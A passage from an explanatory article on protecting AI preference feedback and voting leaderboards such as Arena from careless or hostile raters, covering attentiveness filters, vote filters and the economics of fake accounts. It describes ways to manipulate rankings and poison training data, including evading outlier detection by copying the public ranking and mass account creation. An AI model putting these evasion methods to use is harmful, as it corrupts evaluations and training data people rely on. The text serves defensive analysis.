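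The researchers also looked at conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot. Paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. A filter that considered a user's other messages identified poor-quality messages more accurately than one that judged each message alone. This test assessed the quality of users' messages, so it doesn't show whether the filter would catch dishonest ratings.

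Ju and colleagues' trolls are also easier to detect because each keeps the same account. Someone who opens a new account for every rating has no rating history to judge.

### Comparing answers from unequal models

Cai and Li found a way to test users on their own questions. The platform gets one answer from a strong model and the other from a weaker one, without saying which is which. People who read the answers should pick the strong model's more often than people who click at random:

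chance of picking the strong model's answer = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's commitment rate, and μ is how often a careful user would pick the strong model's answer. If μ is 0.74, someone who reads every pair picks it 74% of the time, someone who reads half of them 62%, and someone who reads none 50%.

In 50 comparisons, a careful user will pick the strong model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. If a platform kept everyone who picked it at least 31 times, it would retain about 98% of careful users and 6% of random clickers. Smaller lapses are much harder to detect. It would take about 950 comparisons to distinguish a user who reads every pair from one who answers a fifth of them without reading, allowing a 5% chance of each kind of mistake.

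Cai and Li's algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users instead of using a fixed cutoff. It starts with a guess, estimates each person's η from their choices, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the values settle. They prove that the result approaches the truth as the numbers of users and comparisons grow. The proof relies on showing that, with enough data, the algorithm has only one possible stopping point, so it can't get stuck on a wrong answer.

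The proof assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate it. With 50 comparisons and a true value of 0.74, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.06. This error matters little if the platform only wants to rank users, because whoever picks the strong model more often still ranks higher.

Differences between users are a bigger problem. A user who reads every pair will pick the strong model 60% of the time if it gives the better answer to only 60% of their questions. A user who reads a fifth of the pairs and guesses on the rest will also pick it 60% of the time if it always gives the better answer. An expert whose questions are too hard for both models can therefore look careless. Grouping users by subject, as Cai and Li propose, would help if the questions within each subject are about equally hard.

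They tested the method on 400 simulated users, who each made about 50 comparisons. A reward model supplied the careful choices, and the rest were random. They then kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their labels with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model beat its original version.

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Top 80% by estimate | Chosen by true attentiveness |
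|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering had no effect when the same model wrote both answers, as the formula predicts. A moderate difference in quality between the two answers worked as well as a huge one, so the deliberately worse answer shown to users doesn't have to be very bad. On another set of prompts, filtering raised the win rate from 67% to 73% for one mix of users, but only to 68% for another. The best share of users to drop depended on how many were careless.

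These results probably overstate how well the method works, because a reward model stood in for the careful users and also judged the trained model. No real users took part. However, scores on separate tests of knowledge and mathematics did rise slightly.

Cai and Li designed the method for careless users. It would also drop a hostile user who always picks the worse answer, because that person rarely chooses the strong model. But someone who sabotages only 5% of the pairs would still pick the strong model about 72% of the time. The method may also exclude honest people who prefer the weak model's answers, perhaps because those answers are shorter. Giving users with low estimates less weight, instead of dropping them, would keep some of their feedback.

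### Public voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a well-known example of volunteer feedback. Anyone can ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, voters learn the models' names right after voting and sometimes get to try unreleased models under codenames. Votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, which makes it harder to favor a company.

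These rewards cost the site little and attract people who are curious about AI. But users don't have to vote carefully to get them, since a random click reveals the names just as quickly as a considered vote.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into scores. It requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking, according to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The votes also become preference data. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced the release of 140,000 conversations from the spring and summer of 2025, each with the two models and the verdict (a win, a tie or "both bad"). Arena also shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. A dishonest vote could therefore distort both the ranking and a later model's training.

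Some people also bet money on Arena's scores. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists such bets, with about $95,000 traded in total. That is small compared with what a high ranking might be worth to an AI company.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several defences:

- In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common ones. The filter removes about 10% of all votes.
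- At the same time, it strengthened a filter for conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to. Fewer than 4% of votes fall into this group.
- In September 2025, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.
- In January 2026, it started applying its filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly.

The percentages show what share of votes the filters remove, but not how many of those votes were hostile. Many people may repeat a popular test question or ask a model its name without meaning harm.

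Filters for unusual voters also can't correct a weakness that most voters share. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it blamed on voters' taste for confident, heavily formatted answers. Surge sells expert labeling, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The voters also knew better than Surge what they wanted from their own questions. Arena does adjust its scores for length and formatting.

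### What each defence adds to the cost of an attack

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the Arena team to compare defences by how much they cost an attacker. Leaving out one-time preparation, the cost is

(actions needed / actions allowed per account) × price of an account + actions needed × cost per action

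where an action is a question or a vote. If an attack takes 1,000 actions, the site allows ten per account and accounts cost $1, the accounts cost $100. Halving the limit or doubling the price raises that to $200. Huang and colleagues say that Arena already had rate limits, protection against bots and a way to detect malicious users when they began.

Requiring a login makes an account harder to get. Honest people usually have an email address or phone number already, so logging in takes them little extra effort, but they may behave differently when they are not anonymous. For rate limits, the researchers suggest starting from how much honest people use the site, for example their median usage. A limit at the median would restrict about half of honest users.

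The site could also reject or give less weight to prompts that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per action. This defense would work less well for models whose answers are easy to recognize, and honest people couldn't reuse a favorite test question.

One test for malicious users on a site that ranks AI models by votes starts from the current ranking, which predicts how often honest people prefer each model. The site calculates how likely a person's votes would be if that person were honest, then does the same for thousands of simulated honest users. It flags anyone whose votes are less likely than those of 99% of the simulated users. The test therefore wrongly flags about 1% of honest people, and a larger share of those with unusual tastes.

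An attacker can avoid this by following the public ranking on every other vote. The researchers propose publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out. Larger alterations make attackers easier to catch but make the public ranking less accurate. Huang and colleagues concede that no such test would stop a rich attacker who hired many real people to vote.

Another defence is to choose who votes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers rate notes that add context to misleading posts. An attacker's main cost is maintaining accounts. The proposed defence recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested from a sample of contributors, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. If X asks 1% of contributors, an attacker needs 100 times as many accounts. Some defences also delay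 helpful notes.

Arena has done something similar, though to collect more votes rather than as a defence. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and an attacker can't choose when this happens.

### How much an account should cost

Suppose 1,000 people have split their votes evenly between two models, A and B. One extra vote for A raises its share by 0.05 percentage points. If each point is worth $40 to someone, that vote is worth $2. An account that votes five times before the platform removes it is worth about $10, if those votes still count afterwards. To deter this person, the platform must make accounts cost more than $10 or remove them sooner.

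Catching hostile users sooner means judging people on less evidence. For example, a platform that suspects someone of promoting A might remove any new account whose first few votes all go to A.

| Votes before removal | Value of a fake account | Honest newcomers removed if they like both equally | Honest newcomers removed if they pick A 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | $4 | 25% | 56% |
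| 3 | $6 | 13% | 42% |
| 5 | $10 | 3% | 24% |
| 10 | $20 | 0.1% | 6% |

If accounts cost $5, the platform has to act after two votes, and it then removes a quarter of newcomers who have no preference and more than half of those who like A. The rule also biases the result against A, because it removes A's honest supporters and none of B's.

Raising the price avoids those mistakes but discourages people from taking part. A volunteer who came to ask one question is unlikely to pay a $10 deposit, even a refundable one. If the platform wrongly flags 5% of honest volunteers and keeps their deposits, the average cost to an honest volunteer is 50 cents, which may be more than the vote was worth to them.

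The platform could instead ignore each account's first 80 votes. If a vote takes 30 seconds and the attacker's time is worth $15 an hour, casting those votes would cost $10 per account, or much less with software. But honest people would rarely cast that many. About 70% of the votes in Arena's data were the first in their session, so an average session had about 1.4 votes. At that rate, a newcomer would need about 56 sessions before a vote counted.

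Deleting a fake account's earlier votes is easier on honest users, since the platform can wait until it has more evidence. If accounts cost $1, the platform has to delete the votes of at least 90% of fake accounts before anyone acts on the result. This works for a ranking because the platform can recalculate it, but removing a vote's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

More honest votes also help. With 10,000 votes, each extra one is worth 20 cents, so a five-vote account is worth only $1. New models are the easiest to manipulate because they have few votes. Arena shows them more often, which should shorten the time they are vulnerable.

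None of these prices would deter someone who mainly wants to do harm. If a point is worth $4,000 to them, five votes are worth about $1,000, and no volunteer would accept a sign-up cost that high. The platform then has to limit the combined influence of new accounts, much as reputation weights limit one person's influence. If new accounts together never have more than 2% of the total weight, they can't move an even split by more than one point, however many there are. But honest newcomers share that 2%, so if an attacker opens 99 accounts for every honest one, the honest newcomers are left with 0.02%.
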